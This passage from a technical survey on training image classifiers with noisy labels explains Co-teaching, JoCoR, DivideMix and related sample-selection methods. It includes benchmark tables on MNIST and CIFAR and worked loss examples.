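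Xia and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 40% asymmetric noise such as T-shirts labelled "shirt". Co-teaching alone reached 68.1% accuracy. Adding a plain mean gave 71.0%, the outlier-resistant mean 72.9%, the bonus without the mean 81.0%, and both together 83.1%. Most of the gain here came from the bonus, which gives neglected examples a chance to be selected. On CIFAR-10, the full method was zero to about two points more accurate than Co-teaching in most settings. Their mathematical bounds describe how accurately a mean of observed losses estimates the underlying average. They do not prove that correct labels have the lower loss, so they don't extend Theorem 1 to new kinds of noise.

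### Where the theorems stop

The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 assume that every picture in a class has the same chance of being mislabelled. If the chance depends on the picture, a mislabelled picture can have a lower loss than a correctly labelled one, even when the correct label is the most common one for each picture. Suppose people would label the wolf in the snow "wolf" 40% of the time, "dog" 35% and "cat" 25%, and would label a particular husky "dog" 55% of the time and "wolf" 45%. If both are labelled "wolf", the ideal network gives the real wolf a loss of 0.92 and the husky 0.80.

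*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that selection by small loss works well only when the noise does not depend on the picture. On CIFAR-10 with 20% picture-dependent noise, Co-teaching reached 88.7% accuracy and ordinary training 87.2%. At 60% noise, Co-teaching fell to 34.6% and ordinary training to 44.6%.

Their own method gives each picture its own cutoff, the average of the losses it would have under every possible label. Of the pictures in the first table, the clear wolf has a loss of 0.105 and a cutoff of 2.18, the wolf in the snow has a loss of 1.20 and a cutoff of 1.34, and the husky has a loss of 3.91 and a cutoff of 2.85, so the method keeps both wolves and removes the husky. The cutoff can never be below ln c, the loss when all c classes are equally likely, so the method always keeps a correctly labelled picture if the network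 gives its true class a probability above 1/c.

Removing wrong labels is harder. If the network gives the husky 45% "wolf", 52% "dog" and 3% "cat", the loss for the wrong label "wolf" is 0.80, below the cutoff of 1.65, so the label stays. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions. They prove that the method then separates correct from wrong labels perfectly if data and network capacity are unlimited, the term has a suitable weight, and the correct label is the most likely one for every picture. At 60% picture-dependent noise, the method reached 79.7%.

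Cheng and colleagues drop the assumption that noise depends only on the class, but like Gui and colleagues and Northcutt and colleagues, they still assume that each picture has a true class on the list. The theorems therefore do not cover the football badge, though one can extend T with rows for unknown classes. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that their method may cope with such pictures, because an example with nearly equal probabilities for all classes reaches no cutoff, so the method does not count it for any class. This would exclude the badge only if the network gave wolf, dog and cat nearly equal probabilities.

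## Benchmarks with artificially wrong labels: Co-teaching

The theorems about the small-loss rule assume a network that has already learned how often each label occurs in each class. A training method, however, has to select examples while the network is still learning, and its selection affects what the network learns next. Researchers usually test selection methods on artificial label noise, because they then know which labels are wrong and can measure selection precision. Much of this work builds on Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues published in 2018.

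### Decoupling and MentorNet

Co-teaching combines ideas from two earlier methods, Decoupling and MentorNet. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) introduced Decoupling in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*. Because wrong labels may dominate the updates late in training, they train two networks from different random starting weights and update both only on examples where their predicted classes differ. As the networks improve, they disagree less often, so updates become rarer.

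Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the disagreement rule on 13,233 photographs of faces that came with names but no gender labels. An online service guessed each person's gender from the name, which produced wrong labels for unisex names such as Morgan and Leslie. The two networks trained normally for the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps and then switched to the rule. Their accuracy fell less later in training than the accuracy of the competing methods.

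They also proved that the expected number of updates stays bounded for a simple linear classifier and random label flips. The classifiers can still end up inaccurate, because two classifiers that agree on a wrong answer never correct it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a dataset without label noise on which two randomly initialised classifiers very probably end with an error rate of at least one eighth.

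Decoupling also cannot avoid wrong labels, because its rule for when to update does not use the label. Han and colleagues measured its selection precision on MNIST and found it no better than using all the data.

In *MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one network, the MentorNet, uses the loss to weight each training example for another, the StudentNet. The MentorNet can learn how to set the weights from examples whose correct labels are known, in this case 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without correct labels, the method needs a fixed rule, such as the "self-paced" rule, which includes an example only if its loss is below a cutoff. The self-paced rule is the small-loss rule with a single network choosing its own training data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a 101-layer network reached 69% accuracy with ordinary training, 85% with the self-paced rule and 89% with the learned weights.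 At 80% noise, the figures were 18%, 28% and 49%.

A single network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it gives the husky labelled "wolf" a probability of 0.6 for "wolf". The loss is 0.51, low enough for selection, so the network trains on the wrong label. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.22, and the husky is even more likely to be selected again. Han and colleagues designed Co-teaching to interrupt this loop.

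### How Co-teaching works

Co-teaching trains two networks, f and g, with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Each epoch T goes as follows:

1. The method shuffles the training set and splits it into batches, of 128 examples in the experiments.
2. For each batch, f computes the loss of every example and picks the share R(T) with the lowest loss. Separately, g does the same with its own losses.
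3. f takes a training step on g's picks, and g takes a training step on f's picks.
4. After the last batch, the method computes the share R for the next epoch.

The share follows a fixed schedule:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1).

Here τ is the share of examples that the method eventually drops, and T_k is the epoch at which it reaches that share. Han and colleagues set τ to the true noise rate and T_k to 10. With 45% noise, R is 0.775 at epoch 5 and 0.55 from epoch 10 on, so each network then picks 71 of the 128 examples in a batch.

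R, the fraction of examples kept, starts at 1 while the networks are still learning general patterns, and falls before they would memorise the wrong labels. Its final value, 1 − τ, is the share of labels that are correct, so if the losses ranked the examples perfectly, the networks would keep all the correctly labelled examples and only those.

The exchange in step 3 separates Co-teaching from self-paced MentorNet. Suppose f gives the husky's label a probability of 0.6, while g, which started from different weights, gives it 0.1. Then only f picks the husky, and the exchange keeps f from training on its own mistake. g does train on the husky once, but Han and colleagues expect this to do limited damage, since networks learn the patterns in clean data first.

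The exchange can only help while the networks make different mistakes. If both have learned to label huskies as wolves, each passes the other the same mislabeled examples. Each network also fills its quota from every batch, even if that means selecting OOD examples. It ranks examples from all classes together, which causes problems when some classes are rare.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, 50% symmetric noise and 20% symmetric noise. They trained a nine-layer network for 200 epochs, repeated each experiment five times, and averaged the test accuracy over the last ten epochs. Co-teaching's competitors included the self-paced version of MentorNet and F-correction, which estimates the transition matrix from an ordinarily trained network to correct the loss.

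| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52% | 0.24% | 58.03% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05% | 79.61% | 81.15% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05% | 98.80% | 95.70% | 96.70% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50% | 6.61% | 48.80% | 58.14% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87% | 59.83% | 51.49% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
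| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25% | 84.55% | 80.44% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99% | 1.60% | 26.05% | 31.60% | 34.81% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21% | 41.04% | 25.80% | 39.00% | 41.37% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55% | 61.87% | 44.52% | 52.13% | 54.23% |

Co-teaching had the highest accuracy in all six settings with heavy noise. With 20% symmetric noise, F-correction beat it on every dataset, by more than seven points on CIFAR-100. F-correction depends on a good estimate of the transition matrix. Under pair noise, the estimate is so poor that F-correction's accuracy on MNIST falls far below the 10% expected from guessing.

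Self-paced MentorNet also selects by small loss, so the gap between it and Co-teaching roughly measures what the second network adds. The gap is 14 points on CIFAR-10 with pair noise but at most three with symmetric noise. Every method did poorly on CIFAR-100 with pair noise, where Co-teaching was less than three points above ordinary training. *Cooperative Learning for Noisy Supervision* (2021) later reran several of these settings and reports similar accuracies for Co-teaching. With 45% pair noise, for example, it reports 72.74% on CIFAR-10 and 34.08% on CIFAR-100.

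Han and colleagues plotted the selection precision but didn't report the numbers. On MNIST, MentorNet and Co-teaching had about equal precision with symmetric noise, and Co-teaching had higher precision with pair noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair noise, Gui and colleagues found that the examples Co-teaching selected were hardly cleaner than the full training set, which fits the small gain in accuracy.

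Averaging accuracy over the last ten epochs understates how well ordinary training can do, because by then the network has memorised the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's small MNIST network was more accurate at its best epoch with 60% of the labels wrong than Co-teaching was at the end of training with 50% wrong. The comparison is indirect because the networks and settings differ, but it suggests that on an easy dataset, stopping early can do as well as selecting examples by their loss.

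### Should the two networks differ or agree?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that Co-teaching gradually loses the benefit of its second network. They trained pairs of networks on MNIST and measured the distance between their output probabilities, which shrank during training with Co-teaching but usually stayed large with Decoupling's rule. Co-teaching's networks differ only because of their random starting weights, and they become more alike as they learn from the same batches. Once they pick nearly the same examples, swapping the picks changes almost nothing, and Co-teaching behaves like a single network that selects its own training examples.

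Their remedy, Co-teaching+, adds Decoupling's rule. In each batch it keeps only the examples for which the networks predict different classes. From these, each network picks the fraction R with the lowest loss for the other to train on. If the networks agree on 100 of 128 examples and R is 0.5, each trains on only 14. Yu and colleagues ran plain Co-teaching for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, and for 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, before switching to this rule.

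In the paper that introduced Co-teaching+, it was more accurate than Co-teaching on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ reached 41.19% accuracy, against 37.09% for Co-teaching and 19.58% for ordinary training. Neither method helped much under 45% pair noise, where Co-teaching+ reached 26.54%, Co-teaching 27.41% and ordinary training 26.14%.

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, did the opposite and pushed the two networks to agree. Their method, JoCoR, gives each example one joint loss:

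joint loss = (1 − λ) × (loss in network 1 + loss in network 2) + λ × disagreement.

The disagreement term is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all classes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class. It is zero when their predictions are identical. JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss and trains both networks on them.

For instance, one network might give the husky probabilities of 0.45 for wolf, 0.52 for dog and 0.03 for cat, while the other gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The losses for the label "wolf" are then 0.80 and 2.30, and the disagreement is 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the joint loss is 1.90. If both networks give a clear wolf the same probabilities, with 0.90 for wolf, its joint loss is 0.11. The first network alone might have selected the husky, but the joint loss makes that unlikely.

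Wei and colleagues compared the three methods, again averaging over the last ten epochs. In their asymmetric noise, half of the classes have 40% of their labels wrong, and the other classes have no wrong labels.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 52.66% | 89.82% | 95.80% | 96.64% |
| MNIST, symmetric 80% | 23.43% | 79.73% | 58.92% | 84.89% |
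| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 42.71% | 71.30% | 57.05% | 79.41% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 69.43% | 73.78% | 68.84% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 16.97% | 34.96% | 40.04% | 43.49% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 27.29% | 28.35% | 33.62% | 32.70% |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Co-teaching+ was 14 points worse than Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, although Yu and colleagues had found it better in that setting. Wei and colleagues used a deeper network than Yu and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network had only two convolutional layers, and this may partly explain the reversal. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse of Co-teaching+ on MNIST with 80% noise to the small number of examples that pass both filters.

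A third comparison, in *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), also had mixed results. Co-teaching+ had a higher test error than Co-teaching under symmetric noise at every rate in all three benchmarks, but a lower error in two of the three under pair noise of 30% and 40%.

To find out where JoCoR's gain comes from, Wei and colleagues set λ to 0, which removes the term that penalizes disagreement but keeps the joint selection. Accuracy dropped to about the level of Co-teaching, so most of the gain comes from making the networks agree. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' view that two networks are useful because they stay different. A practical drawback of JoCoR is that Wei and colleagues chose λ using correctly labelled validation images. When the validation labels are noisy too, they suggest using the low-loss validation examples.

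### Objections and the noise rate

The reviewers of Han and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, raised several objections. Two of them criticised the assumption that the noise rate is known, and asked what happens when τ is wrong. The published paper has a test of this on MNIST:

| Noise | τ = half the true rate | τ = 0.75 × true rate | τ = true rate | τ = 1.25 × true rate | τ = 1.5 × true rate |
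|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 45% | 66.74% | 77.86% | 87.63% | 97.89% | 69.47% |
| Symmetric 50% | 75.89% | 82.00% | 91.32% | 98.62% | 79.43% |
| Symmetric 20% | 94.94% | 96.25% | 97.25% | 98.90% | 99.39% |

Dropping somewhat more than the true share of wrong labels improved accuracy in every case, probably because the kept examples nearest the cutoff are the most doubtful. Dropping far too many examples under heavy noise left the networks with too little data. Under pair noise, changing τ by a quarter moved accuracy by about ten points, more than Co-teaching's lead over MentorNet. The ranking of methods in these benchmarks therefore depends partly on how well each method's settings suit the noise. Han and colleagues say that users can estimate the noise rate from validation data, but they use the true rate in all their main experiments, and so do Wei and colleagues.

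Yu and colleagues allow for a poor estimate of the noise rate by continuing to lower the keep rate after epoch 10, until the method drops twice the estimated share of examples. With an estimate of 30%, it keeps 70% at epoch 10 and 40% at the end. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) found the fixed schedule suboptimal when the noise rate is unknown. Its method sets the drop rate for each batch, capped at 50%, from the number of examples on which the two networks disagree.

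One reviewer also noted that Co-teaching assumes an even spread of wrong labels across batches, but chance alone makes the spread uneven. With 45% noise, a batch of 128 has about 58 wrong labels on average, but roughly one batch in seven has 64 or more. In those batches, each network still picks 71 examples, so at least seven are mislabelled even if the ranking is perfect. Sun and colleagues blame this assumption for the weak results of batch-wise selection on real data. Ranking the whole training set before each epoch avoids the problem but requires passing every example through the network at least twice per epoch. Sun and colleagues' method approximates a cutoff for the whole dataset while still working batch by batch.

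The same reviewer wanted results over a range of noise rates, because Han and colleagues had tested only three settings. *Mitigating Memorization* later reported them. On its easiest benchmark, Co-teaching's test error rose gradually from 8.8% without noise to 11.0%, 14.1% and 19.4% with 20%, 40% and 60% symmetric noise. Another reviewer wanted a test on ImageNet, and the Tiny-ImageNet results are a partial substitute.

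Two reviewers asked for theory, and one found the method very similar to co-training, an older technique with good theoretical support. Co-training starts with some examples known to be correctly labelled and lets two classifiers, each using a different set of features, label further examples for each other. Han and colleagues replied that the older theory does not carry over, because Co-teaching needs only one set of features and no labels known to be correct, and relies on the order in which networks memorise examples. Gui and colleagues have since offered a theoretical justification for ranking by loss, but it covers only a single network and does not explain what exchanging examples between two networks adds.

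Han and colleagues argued that the schedule depends only on how networks memorise, not on the dataset. On MNIST, they varied T_k and the shape of the decline in 27 combinations of schedule and noise. Accuracy for each noise type stayed within about 1.2 points in all but one case, where it fell from about 88% to 75.56%. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), however, found that the schedule is often critical to accuracy and that random schedules barely improve on ordinary training. It proposes an automatic search for a schedule that suits each dataset. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) found that the best epoch at which to stop lowering the keep rate changes with the noise level, so it starts Co-teaching from networks it has already trained.

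## Benchmarks with artificially wrong labels: DivideMix

Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate, and it throws away the pictures it doesn't select. DivideMix avoids both problems by using the losses to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and by keeping the pictures with doubtful labels as unlabeled training data. The first idea came from a method published a year earlier.

### Fitting two curves to the losses

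Early in training, the losses of all the examples form two overlapping groups, a low one with mostly correct labels and a high one with mostly wrong labels. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) described these groups with a mixture model, which treats each loss as a random draw from one of two probability distributions. The expectation–maximisation algorithm fits the model by repeatedly computing the probability that each example came from each distribution, then using those probabilities to re-estimate each distribution's shape and share of the examples. The high-loss distribution's share is an estimate of the noise rate, so nobody has to supply that rate.

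Arazo and colleagues scaled the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and used beta distributions, whose density at a loss ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(α−1) × (1 − ℓ)^(β−1). A beta distribution can be symmetric or skewed, depending on α and β. They preferred it to the Gaussian, which is always symmetric, because the losses of correctly labelled examples cluster near zero.

The network then trains on refurbished labels. If v is the fitted probability that an example's given label is wrong, that label has weight 1 − v and the class the network predicts has weight v. Arazo and colleagues combined this with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two pictures and of their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, the combination ended training at 86.6% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone. When they replaced v with a fixed 0.2 for every example, accuracy dropped to 74.6%.

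With Gaussians in the same setting, accuracy fell to 83.5%, and the AUC for separating wrong labels from correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) went back to Gaussians in *DivideMix*. They found that the beta mixture tends to produce flat curves and fails when the noise is asymmetric, whereas a Gaussian can be as narrow as the data require. Arazo and colleagues compared the mixtures under symmetric noise, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Li and colleagues' tests of DivideMix's parts did not include a beta version, so it is unclear how much accuracy the change gained. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) later chose the beta mixture for text, again because it can fit lopsided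 distributions.

### How DivideMix works

DivideMix uses semi-supervised learning, which means training on some examples with labels and others without, usually by guessing the missing labels. It trains two networks, A and B, as follows:

1. Both networks warm up on all the data, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before each later epoch, A computes the loss of every training example, and the method fits two Gaussians to these losses. The probability that an example belongs to the Gaussian with the lower mean is w, the example's clean probability. B's losses produce a separate set of values for w.
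3. The method splits the data for B using the values from A. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels and form the labelled set. The others lose their labels and form the unlabelled set. A trains on the split that comes from B. With 90% noise, the threshold is 0.6.
4. The networks then train in turn. Each batch contains equally many labelled and unlabelled pictures, with two randomly altered copies of each.
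5. Labelled pictures get a refined label, w × y + (1 − w) × p, where y is the given label and p is the average prediction of the network in training over the two copies.
6. Unlabelled pictures get a guessed label, the average prediction of both networks over the copies.
7. The method sharpens both kinds of label by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. T is 0.5, so this squares the probabilities.
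8. The network trains on blends of these pictures and labels.

For example, suppose the low-loss Gaussian has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 and accounts for 60% of the examples, while the other has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2 and accounts for 40%. An example with a scaled loss of 0.3 then has a w of 0.75, so DivideMix keeps its label. At a scaled loss of 0.4, w is 0.09, and DivideMix discards the label.

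For the picture of the wolf in the snow, the network predicted 0.30 wolf, 0.60 dog and 0.10 cat. If w is 0.75, the refined label is 0.825 wolf, 0.15 dog and 0.025 cat, and sharpening raises wolf to 0.97. The network then trains on a nearly correct label, although its own prediction is wrong. If w is 0.09 and both networks make the same prediction, a guessed label replaces the correct one. Sharpening raises dog from 0.60 to 0.78, which makes the wrong guess more certain.

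The same procedure helps with the husky. If one network gives it a 0.97 probability of being a dog and the other gives 0.52, the sharpened guess is 0.91 dog. The football badge also gets a guessed label, but that label can only be a combination of wolf, dog and cat.

The blending in step 8 comes from MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that Berthelot and colleagues introduced in 2019. It pairs each picture with a random partner from the batch and takes a weighted average of the two pictures and of their labels, with at least half the weight on the original. Blending 60% of the husky with 40% of a clear wolf gives a label of about 0.55 dog and 0.45 wolf.

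The training loss has three parts:

total loss = labelled loss + λ × unlabelled loss + penalty.

The loss on labelled examples is cross-entropy. The loss on unlabelled examples is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the guessed label. It can't exceed 2, so one bad guess has a limited effect.

The penalty prevents the network from putting every picture in the same class, which under heavy noise would be an easy way to match its own guesses. It compares the average prediction over the batch with an even spread across the c classes, and equals the sum over classes of (1/c) × ln((1/c) / average prediction for the class). With three classes, it is zero if the average predictions are equal and 0.51 if they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The even spread suits CIFAR, where all classes are the same size, but not every dataset.

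Li and colleagues chose λ for each setting on a small validation set. They used 0 on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise, 25 to 50 with heavier symmetric noise, and 150 on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise or more. With λ at 0, the unlabelled pictures affect the network only as the smaller part of blends with labelled pictures and through the penalty. DivideMix does not need the noise rate to split the data, but its users still have to adjust λ to suit the noise, and at 90% noise the threshold as well.

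### Overconfidence during warm-up

The split depends on the losses forming two groups by the end of warm-up. Li and colleagues found that the split works with symmetric noise but fails with asymmetric noise. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the network had already fitted many of the wrong labels and its predictions were highly confident. Most examples had a scaled loss near zero, so the mixture model could not separate correct labels from wrong ones.

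When 40% of a class's examples are mislabelled as one other class, even the ideal network's losses are only 0.51 for correct labels and 0.92 for wrong ones, so a little memorisation is enough to merge the two groups of losses.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward uncertain predictions during warm-up. They subtract the entropy from the cross-entropy loss:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_c ln p_c).

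Under cross-entropy alone, an example's loss keeps falling as the probability of the given label approaches 1. When the entropy term is added and there are three classes, the combined loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.68, so training doesn't push the probability any higher.

In Li and colleagues' plots, the entropy term spread the losses more evenly. After ten more epochs, using the split and semi-supervised training, correctly labelled examples had much lower losses, while most wrongly labelled ones still had high losses. Li and colleagues did not report the accuracy of DivideMix without the entropy term, so the plots are the main evidence that the term helps.

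The length of the warm-up may matter less when people made the labeling mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested small-loss selection on versions of CIFAR labeled by human annotators, and its accuracy was not sensitive to the number of warm-up epochs.

### Results on CIFAR

Li and colleagues trained 18-layer networks for 300 epochs. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs. The column for Arazo and colleagues shows their best version at each noise rate.

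| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching+ | Mixup | Arazo and colleagues | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 82.7% | 88.2% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 57.9% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.1% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 86.6% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 43.9% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 72.3% | – | – | 86.3% | 92.1% |
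| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 61.8% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 8.8% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 47.6% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 20.5% | 31.0% |

DivideMix had the highest accuracy in every row. Its lead over Arazo and colleagues' method is about two points on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise and twelve on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise. Under light noise, simpler methods come close. At its best epoch, mixup alone reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, compared with 96.1% for DivideMix. DivideMix also led on the web datasets Clothing1M and WebVision.

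The symmetric noise in the table replaces labels with random ones that can happen to be correct, so "80%" noise on CIFAR-10 makes only 72% of the labels wrong. When Li and colleagues made exactly 80% wrong, DivideMix's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 79.8%.

*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for still heavier noise. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix reached 57.6% accuracy at a nominal noise rate of 92%, 51.3% at 95% and 17.2% at 98%. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 55.1% with 40% asymmetric noise, against 74.6% with 50% symmetric noise. Some newer methods in the same comparison exceed 75% with the asymmetric noise. The entropy term may therefore not be enough when asymmetric noise affects a hundred classes.

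### What each part adds

Li and colleagues removed parts of DivideMix one at a time. The table again shows accuracy over the last ten epochs.

| Version | CIFAR-10, sym. 50% | CIFAR-10, sym. 90% | CIFAR-10, asym. 40% | CIFAR-100, sym. 50% | CIFAR-100, sym. 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.1% | 74.2% | 31.0% |
| Two networks in training, one at test | 93.7% | 74.2% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 29.2% |
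| One network throughout | 93.3% | 73.2% | 90.6% | 71.7% | 27.2% |
| No refined labels | 94.2% | 73.0% | 86.3% | 73.9% | 26.3% |
| No averaging over altered copies | 93.5% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 72.6% | 26.4% |
| One network, split and original MixMatch | 92.3% | 68.6% | 85.2% | 69.7% | 23.7% |

Removing the second network from DivideMix lowers accuracy by one to four points, whereas in Co-teaching the second network added 14 points on CIFAR-10 with pair noise. About half or more of the gain in DivideMix comes from averaging the two networks' predictions at test time, which has nothing to do with selecting data. Exchanging the splits and guessing labels together add only 0.4 to 2.0 points.

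Refined labels matter most under asymmetric noise, where removing them lowers accuracy by almost six points. Li and colleagues explain that refinement helps when many wrong labels end up in the labelled set. This is likely under asymmetric noise, where the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap. The refined label limits the damage because w is lower for doubtful examples.

The most basic version in the table uses one network, the split and the original MixMatch, and it matches or beats Arazo and colleagues' method under 50% and 90% symmetric noise. Most of DivideMix's accuracy therefore comes from the split and the semi-supervised training together. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, since every version uses both.

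*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) gives some idea of what the split does alone. It ranked CIFAR-10 examples by DivideMix's clean probability, kept a fixed share from the top and trained only on those. In one noise setting, this gave 77.4% accuracy, against 84.8% for full DivideMix. Two other selection rules chose more mislabelled examples but reached 79.7% and 81.9%. A likely reason is that the examples with the lowest losses are clean but also easy, so the network learns little from them.

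Full DivideMix took 4.8 times as long to train as a rival selection rule. When the experimenters cut its training to about the same time, it still reached 83.7%.

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ProMix*, found by contrast that the semi-supervised stage added little. Their method starts from the low-loss examples of each class and adds any others whose given label the network predicts with very high confidence (at least 0.99 on CIFAR-10). With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.3% accuracy with semi-supervised training on the remaining pictures and 93.8% without. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.2% and 60.4%.

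The difference probably lies in how many correctly labelled examples each selection keeps. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' method kept 93.8% of them, with a precision of 96.6%. When a method already keeps nearly all the correctly labelled examples, the pictures it leaves out can add little. DivideMix's own split was almost as good, keeping 92.6% with a precision of 94.4%, although only 28% of all the labels were correct. But Xiao and colleagues had tuned DivideMix's threshold for the best trade-off, which a user could not do without knowing the true labels.

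### How later methods changed the split

Splitting the data by loss and then using semi-supervised training has become a standard way to learn with noisy labels. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) calls it the dominant approach and treats DivideMix as the representative example. Much of the later work keeps the two stages but changes how the data is split.

One common change is to fit a separate mixture for each class. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) does so for radar images, because the loss distribution varied by class and a single mixture divided the losses imprecisely. Gui and colleagues rank examples class by class for the same reason.

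Li, Lu and colleagues also fit one mixture per class, then add to the labelled set any picture that looks like a selected one and has the same given label. They measure similarity with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. Adding this to DivideMix, along with guessed labels that draw on similar pictures, raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, and from 55.1% to 64.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise. Some of the gain may come from what DINOv2 learned from other images.

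Other methods add a third group to the mixture for examples that are neither clearly clean nor clearly mislabelled. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits three Gaussians to the losses of medical images and treats the middle group as difficult examples. *LiNC* (2026) also uses three, but fits them to a trust value that it learns for each example during training. With only two groups, it changed many correct labels. A middle group can separate difficult examples, such as the wolf in the snow, from the other two groups, but mislabelled pictures with middling losses can fall into it too.

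The mixture can also be fitted to quantities other than the loss. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) fits two Gaussians to two measurements of each example, how often its nearest neighbours have a different label and how far it lies from the centre of its class. In the paper's plots, the fit matches the true division between clean and mislabelled examples well, but the plots cover an easy case, MNIST with 10% symmetric noise.

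Some recent methods drop the mixture. Sun and colleagues replace the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the given label on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this range is fixed, they can apply one cutoff per class in every batch. If the labels are not smoothed, the divergence depends only on the confidence in the given label, so it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Their method differs in the cutoff, and it also counts an example as clean if its nearest neighbours share its label and look clean.

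*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) argues against comparing examples only with others that have the same given label. A picture labeled "wolf" can score well compared with other "wolf" pictures and still fit "dog" better. The method therefore keeps an example only if its given class scores higher than every other class. If the scores are right, this would be a better test for the husky than a class-wise mixture.

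*HamBR* (2026) points to two kinds of mislabelled examples that loss mixtures often misclassify as clean: those near the border between classes and those with misleadingly high confidence. Li and colleagues' entropy term addresses the second kind, but only during warm-up.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested how well the loss identifies wrong labels after a network has fitted them. After 40 epochs with 40% asymmetric noise, its networks reproduced at least 99.3% of the wrong labels. Ranking examples by loss then gave an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and a near-chance 0.59 on CIFAR-100. The paper's "label-swap" score, computed from the same trained networks, reached 0.99 and 0.94. The networks therefore still held information about which labels were wrong that the loss no longer captured well.

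## Tests with human-like errors, unequal classes and frozen features

In the standard CIFAR experiments, a program flips labels regardless of what the pictures show, all classes have the same size, and the network is trained from scratch. Real projects often differ on all three points. People mislabel the pictures that confuse them, some classes are rare, and many developers train only a small classifier on top of a pretrained network. Researchers have tested the small-loss rule under each of these conditions. These tests contain no OOD examples, because every picture's true class is one of the dataset's classes.

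### Labels from human workers

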